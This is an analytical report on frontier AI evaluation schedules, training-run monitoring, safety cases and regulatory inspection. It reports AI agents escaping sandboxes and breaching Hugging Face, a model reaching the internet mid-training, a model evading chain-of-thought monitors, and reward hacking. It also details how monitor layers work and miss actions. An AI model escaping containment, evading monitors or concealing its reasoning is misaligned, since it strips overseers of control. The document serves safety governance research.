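Google DeepMind described its figures as an aim, while Anthropic presented its own as commitments. OpenAI promised more generally to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, and gave its twofold rule as an example.

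With ordinary updates, a three-month time limit would usually come due before a compute trigger. For a fourfold trigger to come first, a model's effective compute would have to grow at a rate of 4⁴, or 256-fold, a year. A sixfold trigger would require nearly 1,300-fold growth. Ordinary updates rarely add up to that, so the compute trigger matters mainly for a large new pre-training run. A run that used ten times the effective compute of the last evaluated model would pass the fourfold mark when it was 40% complete, and Anthropic's first policy would have required a test at that point.

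A time limit is also useful because some improvements are hard to express as compute. Better prompts and tools can make a model more capable without any training. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no good way to measure their effect.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision doubled the time limit from three months to six. If a dangerous capability appears at a random moment between evaluations, the average wait for the next evaluation rises from six weeks to three months. But the longer interval also halves the work. A developer with ten active lineages and a four-week evaluation would need 80 team-weeks a year instead of 160. Anthropic had also found the old schedule hard to keep, and disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late.

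The same revision divided the process into two steps. A preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. If so, the model needed a comprehensive assessment too. Otherwise, it needed no further testing unless the executive in charge of the policy ordered it. This made Anthropic's trigger less frequent, but also more precise because the policy now stated which earlier model to compare with.

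### Eight small updates

The choice of comparison can matter more than the size of the trigger. Suppose a developer updates a model eight times, and each update multiplies its effective compute by 1.5. The total increase is

1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6.

Suppose also that the developer must evaluate the model after a fourfold increase. If it compares each version with the last one it evaluated, the increase is 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times after three updates and 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 times after four, so the fourth update needs an evaluation. The count then restarts, and the eighth update needs one too. If the developer instead compares each version with its immediate predecessor, the increase is always 1.5 times, and no update ever needs an evaluation.

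| Trigger | Compared with | Updates that need an evaluation | Largest increase without an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | Last evaluated model | 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th | 1.5x |
| 4x | Last evaluated model | 4th, 8th | 3.4x |
| 6x | Last evaluated model | 5th | 5.1x |
| 2x, 4x or 6x | Immediate predecessor | None | 25.6x |

Suppose each update multiplies effective compute by s, and the developer must run a new evaluation after a k-fold increase since the last evaluated version. The developer then evaluates every nth update, where n is the smallest whole number for which sⁿ is at least k. If the developer instead compares each version with its predecessor, updates that each less than double effective compute never reach even a twofold trigger. A sixfold trigger measured from the last evaluated version is much safer.

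Anthropic's 2024 policy explicitly stated the right comparison. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI specified a starting point, though Google DeepMind's wording, "every 6x in effective compute", suggests a running total.

When a lineage branches, each branch should have its own count, starting from that branch's last evaluated ancestor. Suppose a developer makes a general assistant and a hacking specialist from the same evaluated base, each with three times the base's effective compute. Evaluating the assistant should not reset the count for the specialist, because the specialist has learned things that the assistant has not.

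The example also assumes the developer can tell an update is worth 1.5x. This is easiest when the update is more pre-training on similar data. It is much harder for reinforcement learning, which might be worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on a mathematics test and very little on a biology test. A developer could choose the more convenient figure, or average the two and miss a large gain in one dangerous area. It would be safer to estimate the increase separately for each dangerous capability and use the largest.

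### OpenAI's covered systems

OpenAI dropped its numerical trigger in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI explains that it was releasing better models more often because advances in reasoning could bring out new capabilities with less training. It therefore wanted automated evaluations that could keep pace, with periodic deeper investigations to check them. The framework's change log lists twelve changes but does not mention removing the twofold trigger.

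Version 2 applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. (A Safeguards Report describes the protections for a model and how well they work.) OpenAI gives these examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only its own staff use
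- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer fit
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

A covered model first goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with preset scores that indicate the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or call for a "deep dive", which might include expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on deployment and can act without the group.

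These rules cover some changes that the old trigger missed. For example, opening a model to outside fine-tuning adds no compute but can make the model much more dangerous.

OpenAI's framework covers an incremental update if its capability has increased unexpectedly, but it requires the automated tests only for covered models. OpenAI would therefore have to detect the increase before the tests were required, using ordinary product benchmarks or whatever its staff happened to notice. It could close this gap by running a small set of the automated tests on every update.

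Another provision widens the gap. If a model has not crossed the "High" threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe they are significantly more capable. This presumption is sensible for a compressed model, which is unlikely to be more capable than the original, but it is weaker for a fine-tuned one, especially if the original was just below the threshold and the new training data covers biology or hacking.

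OpenAI's framework sets no fixed time limit for evaluating a model again. OpenAI accepts that a single evaluation gives only a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do, and says it will reassess its evaluations as needed when methods improve. A model that hasn't been retrained could therefore go a long time without another test, even as better tools made it more capable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet SB 53 and the EU Code, adds a useful trigger for re-evaluation. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. For example, if OpenAI released a model because the model could not complete attacks lasting several days, a new scaffold that made such attacks possible would be a reason to evaluate the model again. This kind of trigger is specific to the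 model and its weaknesses, but it covers only the changes that OpenAI anticipated.

The same document describes a way to skip some re-testing. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. Once the stronger safeguards are in place, it matters less whether the next update crosses that threshold, and evaluators can concentrate on the next higher threshold. However, users of a harmless model may face unnecessary restrictions.

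OpenAI describes this framework as the public summary of the fuller one that the EU Code requires. The full version might contain exact trigger points that outsiders cannot see.

### Risk Reports, material changes and new threats

Anthropic still assesses its models on a schedule, but it no longer uses a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for new evaluations. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models, given their capabilities and safeguards. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model affects the report's conclusions.

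A Risk Report can consider several models and the safeguards they share, which separate evaluations might miss. Its deadline doesn't depend on an estimate of effective compute. But a report can rely on earlier test results, so it is not the same as an evaluation. A developer that released the eight updates in the example three weeks apart could fit the whole 25.6-fold increase into six months. The policy rightly compares new models with those in the last report, but it replaces a number with the word "significantly".

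Anthropic also withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. It published extensive reasons for the revision, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Withdrawing the commitment makes re-testing less valuable, because an evaluation reduces risk only if a bad result changes what the developer does.

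Google DeepMind also moved from numerical triggers to judgement. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. A later version of that model needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This rule covers gains from reinforcement learning that a compute trigger might underestimate, but it doesn't require a test after a set number of months or a set total increase in performance.

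Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that became weaker between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Google DeepMind would update its safety cases through adversarial testing and revised accounts of how harm might occur under version 2.0, but under version 3.0 it may update them if monitoring after release shows a need. Version 2.0 also listed what the monitoring should draw on, including attempts at misuse and continued testing, while version 3.0 refers only to monitoring in general.

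The Meta framework that Stelling and colleagues examined sets no evaluation schedule, but it has a trigger for new evaluations that the other frameworks largely lack. Meta holds workshops and other exercises to look for new ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and commits to designing new assessments for those it finds. An old model might then need a new test even if neither the model nor its tools had changed. However, Meta does not say how often it will hold these exercises. Stelling and colleagues criticise the process because it takes effect only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so a model that could help with most of the steps might not trigger it.

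### How developers scored on evaluation frequency

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI first published the most detailed comparison of these commitments in December 2025. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For full marks on the criterion of evaluation frequency, a framework must set out a process for regularly repeating evaluations with the strongest available elicitation. The schedule should depend on both elapsed time and growth in effective compute, and the company should justify it.

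| Score for evaluation frequency | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic |
| 90% | Naver |
| 75% | Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Magic |
| 10% | Google DeepMind |
| 0% | Amazon, Cohere, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |

The median is 5%. Naver, a South Korean internet company, earned its high score with a rule much like Google DeepMind's original one. The rule calls for an evaluation every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Microsoft commits to re-evaluating models at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools.

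These scores rate the companies' written frameworks, not how often the companies test their models. OpenAI scored zero although its framework requires automated evaluations of every frontier model before release. A company that released a new frontier model every two months under that rule would test more often than one that re-evaluated a single model every six months. The zero shows only that OpenAI has not committed to a regular testing schedule, which matters most for models it has already released and for minor updates.

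A perfect score likewise does not show that a schedule is good, because Stelling and colleagues assess whether a company has made a commitment, not how well it would work. They also warn that companies may not do what they promise, as when xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation report its framework had led people to expect. Conversely, a company might test more often than it is willing to promise in public.

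The scores involve some judgement too. The scale has seven levels, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a framework deserves 50% or 75%. One researcher gave the initial scores in this area, and two others checked them for consistency. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons for each score, so readers can also check the scores. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

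Evaluation frequency has little effect on the overall ranking, as it accounts for 1.25% of a company's total score, calculated from the weights that Stelling and colleagues publish. That is still slightly more than the gap between Anthropic, which came first with 34%, and OpenAI, which came second with 33%. The separate scores are therefore a better guide to which companies have committed to regular testing.

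The most important score is also out of date. Anthropic's 100%, the only perfect score, was for the rule in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. That rule is no longer in force because version 3 appeared after the assessment ended.

### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgement

The case for judgement over a fixed rule is strongest when the technology changes in unforeseen ways. Early triggers were based on the assumption that capability would grow mainly with effective compute. Reinforcement learning and better tools then made effective compute harder to estimate, and a fixed multiple of it could require a four-week evaluation of a harmless translation model but none of a small fine-tune on cyberattacks. A deadline can also do harm if evaluators rush to meet it. A poor evaluation that finds nothing may be worse than a late one, because it lets the developer restart the count towards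 the next evaluation.

Judgement is least reliable when a model changes gradually. Staff who review one update at a time can correctly conclude, eight times in a row, that it makes no material difference, and still end up with a very different model. They also make these decisions when a release date is near and the people waiting for the model want a particular answer. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical when the technology is so uncertain, but they argue that it leaves regulators and the public little to verify.

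The law can encourage vague triggers. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as one. A broken promise is easier to prove if the company promised an evaluation after every fourfold increase than if it promised one after a material change. Cautious lawyers would therefore remove the number, even if the company intends to continue testing at the same rate. A regulator could counter this by setting a minimum schedule, so that a company with a precise rule would no longer take on more legal risk than its competitors.

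It is probably best to use fixed triggers as a minimum and let judgement add evaluations but not cancel them. The triggers should count from the last fully evaluated version and include a time limit for models still in use. Every update should also get a screening test, because a small update can be dangerous and nobody can notice an unexpected gain without measuring it.

This need not take much evaluation time. Suppose a developer has ten lineages and updates each of them eight times a year, with every update worth 1.5x. Full evaluations of all 80 updates would take 320 team-weeks, but the developer in the earlier example has only 200 for all its runs. A fourfold trigger would require 20 full evaluations, which would take 80 team-weeks, and screening the other 60 updates would take little more than one team-week. If the updates are evenly spaced, each lineage gets a full evaluation every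 six months, so a six-month time limit would not require any more.

However, the figures four and six are not well founded. Nobody has shown that a model can safely go without another evaluation until its effective compute has grown fourfold, and the right multiple depends on how far the last evaluated version was from a dangerous threshold. A model that failed every step of a simulated attack can probably go longer without another full evaluation than one that completed all but the last step, so a developer could set a wide interval for the first model and evaluate every update of the second.

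A fixed trigger also relies on the developer to estimate effective compute honestly, and in the example a small error could matter. If the developer puts each update at 1.4x instead of 1.5x, it will calculate a 3.8x increase after four updates and postpone the evaluation until the fifth, when the true increase is 7.6x.

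## Reviewing and monitoring runs during training

A rule that triggers a new evaluation applies to a model version that already exists, and by then the model may have spent weeks running code on real computers. During reinforcement learning with tools, a model attempts many tasks while its behaviour is still changing, and it can do damage before anyone has decided whether to evaluate it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to put much more of their safety effort into the training runs themselves.

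### Harm before release

Earlier policies mainly aimed to protect the public from finished models. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only at the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Under both documents, a run below the Critical level therefore faced few conditions until OpenAI wanted to release the resulting model.

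OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during the July evaluation in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Diario TI's news report *OpenAI*. Internal use had exposed failures in OpenAI's long-running model that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

A model can be more dangerous to its developer during training than to the public after release. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. Staff can also give an internal model access to company code, workplace chat and internal infrastructure, which no customer's copy would have. Evaluations add another risk, because evaluators may switch off a model's safeguards and then ask it to attack something.

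### Compulsory monitoring from August

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The company had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so it required monitoring of all Astra's tool use, including when staff used the model for everyday work.

This rule depends much less on forecasting than the methods for choosing which runs to evaluate do. OpenAI monitors all its tool-using runs above a certain level of capability, so it doesn't have to guess which ones will go wrong. It still has to know how capable the model is, which can change during the run. If a model starts below Sol's level and is likely to finish above it, the safe course is to monitor it from the beginning.

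The August rule does not cover models less capable than Sol, or any training without tools. It also does not cover Sol's use of tools outside reinforcement learning and evaluations, although OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents. Most of these omissions make sense if the worry is that a model will break out of its test environment, since a model that only predicts text cannot act. But a small fine-tune on biology data may involve no tools, and monitoring shows only what a model did during a run, not what it could do for someone who misused it. Routine runs would therefore still need screening tests.

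OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference is the computing a model uses to produce its output, as opposed to the computing that adjusts its parameters. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* compares this to devoting a fifth of a computing cluster to policing models, which overstates the amount. If monitored inference makes up half of a run's compute, monitoring adds 10% to the total, and it adds nothing to runs that the rule leaves out. Monitoring still takes a lot of resources, but mostly computing power, which a large developer can buy more easily than specialist time, so it can monitor hundreds of runs that it could never evaluate in depth.

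Under the August rule, the system pages the safety, security and research teams after the most serious alerts. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. eWeek describes the halt as immediate, but in OpenAI's own account people still had to decide, and they could hesitate or fail to answer.

OpenAI also had to ration engineering work. After the July incident, it paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. In mid-August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Its vice-president of research said requirements vary with the level of risk, according to eWeek.

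### Safety cases for frontier runs

Monitoring begins once a model is already acting, but reviewers have to find a safety case convincing before then. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment.

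On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict than an aircraft's or a reactor's. The guidelines were a first version, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

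According to The Indian Express, developers should clean their training data, using both AI agents and manual review, and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task to earn a reward. They should track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block progress if it does so too often. They should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes and find weaknesses, and store transcripts where neither a model nor a careless employee can alter them.

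Under the guidelines, the people who must approve a run also include a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The leaders responsible for a run should be accountable for its safety case and for any incident, and their performance reviews should take both into account. This gives the people who most want the run to proceed a personal reason to look for problems. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically, which addresses one weakness of the August rule.

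Such senior approval is feasible only for a small number of runs. A chief scientist who had to approve 400 runs a year would have to review more than one and a half safety cases every working day, and would soon be approving them without reading them. OpenAI's guidelines apply only to frontier reinforcement learning, and the developer decides which runs count as "frontier". They exclude pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, smaller reinforcement-learning runs, and both internal and external deployment.

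A safety case for one run can look strong when the risk across all runs is large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model tries to break out of its sandbox during a run, a 5% chance that it succeeds if it tries, and a 20% chance that the monitors then fail to stop it in time. If these chances are independent, the risk is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.1%.

The chance of at least one uncontrolled breakout over 200 such runs is 18%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that a model's ability to escape is independent of its ability to avoid the monitors. That assumption is weak, because a model skilled enough to escape is probably also better at avoiding the monitors. If the monitors missed 60% of successful breakouts instead of 20%, the risk per run would triple and the risk over 200 runs would rise to 45%. Reviewers therefore need to test the safeguards together, and someone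 has to add up the risk they accept on each run.

Some of the work can happen before training begins. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a developer could disclose publicly or to trusted partners before a frontier run:

- the expected start and end dates and the expected compute
- a description of the pre-training data, including any biological sequences and steps taken against data poisoning
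- the expected capability level, the potential risks, and whether the model is likely to approach a risk threshold
- the plan for monitoring capabilities and risks during the run.

A written forecast is useful even when it is wrong. If a developer predicted that a model would stay well below a threshold and a checkpoint comes close to it, the discrepancy is a reason to stop and investigate. Because the forecast is on record, nobody can later claim to have expected the result.

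In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing them would put the company far ahead of where it was. The September document supports both judgements. It calls for much more evidence than OpenAI's earlier policies did, but says that developers "should" produce it, and the same company writes and approves the safety case.

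### Detectors, reviewers and people

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the monitoring system in more detail. The system works like the screening and follow-up in the worked example, except that it sorts a model's actions instead of whole runs.

The layer that takes the least compute consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, so they raise many false alarms. Anything they flag goes to a reviewer, another AI model that reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the whole sequence of events and can run code in an isolated environment to check evidence. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares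 the transcript with network records before it decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, because it is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Suppose its models complete a million tasks a day and the probes flag 1% of them. The reviewer then receives 10,000 flagged tasks and 49,500 unflagged ones, so about five-sixths of its work is on activity that looks harmless. Without the random sample, though, OpenAI would have little idea what the probes miss.

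The sample is much better at revealing a type of dangerous action that the probes often miss than at catching a rare but disastrous one. If the probes miss a single dangerous action, there is a 5% chance that the sample includes it. If they miss ten, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 40%, and if they miss 50, it is 92%.

The riskiest activity skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI handles frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, this way. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. Because one turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

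Coverage also varies with capability. Diario TI reports that for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools. For other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, OpenAI monitors only "most" workloads. It monitors weaker models only when staff use them through Codex. Outsiders therefore cannot assume complete coverage below Astra's level. OpenAI may still have followed its August rule for Sol, because "workloads" includes more than reinforcement learning and evaluations.

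### How quickly people can stop a run

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from July. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the real agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that OpenAI has published no independent validation of this result. The test was also easier than a new incident would be, because OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what had happened, and recorded agents cannot change their behaviour in response.

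In September, a model found a gap in the network controls during a training run and reached the live internet. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. This was well within the August target of an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. But this is one case that the monitors caught, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

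Eighteen minutes is fast enough if an attack takes 30 hours but too slow if a model could copy sensitive data in five minutes, so a developer still needs a sandbox that holds without human help. In November OpenAI described a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of receiving the order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The slow part is now noticing the problem and deciding to act. OpenAI built the Control Room into the systems that run the models, so researchers don't have to create an off switch for every new run.

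OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. That was a long interruption for a single gap in network controls. Stopping only the affected run would have delayed less work, but other runs could have had the same gap. A fault in shared infrastructure puts every run that relies on it at risk, no matter how carefully the developer has sorted those runs by capability.

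The strongest criticism of the monitoring concerns the model's written reasoning. In his review of the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, Mowshowitz notes that in some tests the model evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. He expects that reading a model's reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors that also see the model's actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI's system also examines actions, internal activity and network records, so the criticism does not invalidate it. But if reasoning becomes less informative, the reviewer will have to rely more on actions, which may reveal a plan only once the model is carrying it out.

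### Reviews between stages

Lehane (2026) reports in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that, by 9 September, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before broader internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a wider process in which a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment.

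The safeguards change because the model's access changes. During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation. It used its own strongest models to attack these barriers, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Once staff start using a model for ordinary work, the model needs more access to be useful, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and monitoring. After release, OpenAI also has to deal with misuse by outsiders.

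This sequence can miss routine runs. A model that stays in research never reaches the review that precedes internal deployment. The September guidelines still call for a safety case if the model comes from a frontier reinforcement-learning run, but a smaller experimental run may get neither a review nor a safety case. Outside scrutiny also focuses on large runs. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the first phase of METR's planned alignment assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

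OpenAI accepts that these measures slow releases but says they give it more confidence to proceed. This describes the trade-off fairly if a bad review can really stop a model. The company's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it will sometimes give up a planned release, although it made that decision shortly before launch, after it had paid for the training.

A review during the run could save some of that cost. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes tracking how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning and using the results to decide whether to continue a run. A rising rate is a clear warning, but a falling rate is harder to interpret because the model may be behaving better or may have learned to avoid the monitors. OpenAI also uses fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. If their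 results disagreed with the flag rate, that would be a reason to pause the run.

### Searching many runs for one mistake

Developers can also search past runs for a known fault. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded models' reasoning during some reinforcement-learning runs. Its policy forbids this because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would then be less likely to catch the misbehavior.

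OpenAI found the affected runs with a new automated system. These runs had contributed to several released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. The mistake persisted through several rounds of development and release, even though OpenAI knew about the danger and had a rule against it.

Checking how the developer set up a run, such as whether a grader could see the model's reasoning, is much easier than looking for an unknown dangerous capability. A program can search the records for this information without testing the model. If each check took a minute, 400 runs would take less than seven hours. However, the developer has to know what to look for and must have kept the necessary records.

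Finding the runs did not settle how much harm the mistake had done. The effect depends on how many training samples included graded reasoning and how strongly it influenced the reward. OpenAI investigated whether the affected models had become harder to monitor and concluded that there had probably been no substantial effect. It shared a draft with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, before publication. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer agreed with OpenAI's conclusion and judged that its evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.)

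The 80% figure is one expert's judgement about OpenAI's evidence, and some concern remains. The reviewer was also worried about the company's processes, since developers need to reliably prevent such mistakes before they affect several frontier models. OpenAI's September guidelines address this by stating that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. Checking every run's configuration before the run starts would enforce that rule with almost no effort.

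The guidelines also recommend recording where developers have used each model's output. If a misaligned model has generated training data for other models or graded their answers, its faults may have spread beyond its lineage. A developer with these records could trace the affected runs and evaluate them first, instead of potentially having to examine every run that began after the faulty one.

### Anthropic's pauses and 14-day wait

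Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed at the end of August 2026 that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the setting in which a model attempts tasks, such as a simulated computer network. Unlike stopping all reinforcement learning, pausing the riskier environments lets training continue in the others. This works only if the developer can recognise a risky environment in advance, and a coding task that looks harmless can still become dangerous if its sandbox has a security flaw.

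Anthropic also delayed one pre-training run by six weeks while smaller research continued. A model can do little harm during pre-training, so the benefit comes later. The delay postpones every model that would descend from the run and gives staff six more weeks to improve the safeguards for the stages in which those models will act. Letting smaller research continue made the delay less disruptive, and some of that research might produce evidence about the larger run. But the delay did not cover the smaller runs, and it did not increase Anthropic's ability to supervise them.

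Anthropic made these decisions itself and could reverse them. Outside readers also had limited means of checking the risks behind them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their assessment for METR as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report from August, so they could judge whether the report's reasoning was coherent but could not inspect the runs it described.

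When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic's standing rule is to wait 14 days before deploying it internally to help build successor models. The concern is that a flawed model could introduce errors or hidden weaknesses into its successors. One proposal would set a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days.

The table compares these periods for a developer that produces a frontier-advancing model every 120 days. It assumes that the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one, which staff can keep using in the meantime.

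| Wait | Working days for testing | Share of the time between models | Research progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 | 12% | 2.8 days |
| 60 days | About 43 | 50% | 12 days |
| 90 days | About 64 | 75% | 18 days |

Waiting sets research back by less than the length of the wait because research continues with the older model. The loss grows with how much the new model would speed up research. If it doubled the speed, a 90-day wait would lose 90 days of progress at the old rate. The developer's commercial reason to shorten the wait would therefore be strongest when a mistake could spread fastest.

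Fourteen days is probably enough for automated tests and a short expert investigation. The EU's Code of Practice treats twice as long as appropriate for most model evaluations. A 60-day wait would leave time for a full evaluation, repairs and a second test. The longer period makes more sense for a model that will work on its successors with little supervision than for a model that has a person review every change it makes.

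Neither period would help with a model that the developer does not consider frontier-advancing. If Anthropic compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, it could release a series of small updates without triggering either the wait or re-testing.

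## Inspection by regulators and outside evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own approval rules and waiting periods, and their staff decide whether a run has met them. An outside inspector could check those decisions, but it would have far fewer people than the developer and would know much less about the runs. It would also have to choose where to look based partly on what the developer tells it.

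### What public bodies can inspect

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and access to a model's source code, and it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and their work covered the whole Act. The Office has not published how many models it has tested.

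The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on developers' consent. It has over 100 technical staff, which gives it more technical capacity than most public bodies, and it tested more than 30 models in the roughly two years to December 2025. That is roughly 15 a year, about as many as would newly pass a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute, but far fewer than the 400 runs a year in the earlier example of a single developer.

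The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is harder to assess from outside because its public record consists mostly of individual evaluations, such as its September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, and OpenAI was among the first companies to sign one.

One result of that agreement shows why a small body should not divide its time among too many evaluations. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, and with less time it would have recorded them as harmless. After more work, the team combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent's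 instructions, and the full attack succeeded about half the time.

An inspector that can examine only a few runs in depth can choose them using the developer's notifications and risk reports, incident reports, and tips from staff. The developer writes most of these, however, and can describe a worrying run as routine, either dishonestly or by mistake. Computing records are a useful cross-check because the inspector can get them from a cloud company. If the runs on a developer's list account for only 70% of the computing it used for training, the inspector should ask about the other 30%.

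### When skipping an evaluation pays

Inspections can find dangers that the developer missed. They also give the developer a reason to do its own work properly, including on runs that nobody inspects. Suppose the developer saves c by skipping an evaluation that it owes. The inspector examines the run with probability q, discovers the omission with probability d if it does, and then imposes a penalty F. The expected penalty is the product of the three, so a developer that cares only about money complies when

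q × d × F > c.

For example, if skipping an evaluation saves a developer $2 million, the inspector examines 10% of runs, and an inspection exposes the omission 80% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $25 million to deter the omission. California's maximum fine of $1 million could not deter this developer even if inspection and detection were certain. The EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million, which is enough to deter the omission even if the inspector examines just one run in 200.

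A flagship model is different because skipping the work may allow an earlier release. If the earlier release is worth $100 million, even a $600 million fine deters a developer from skipping the work only if the chance of inspection is above 21%. Regulators will also rarely impose the maximum fine.

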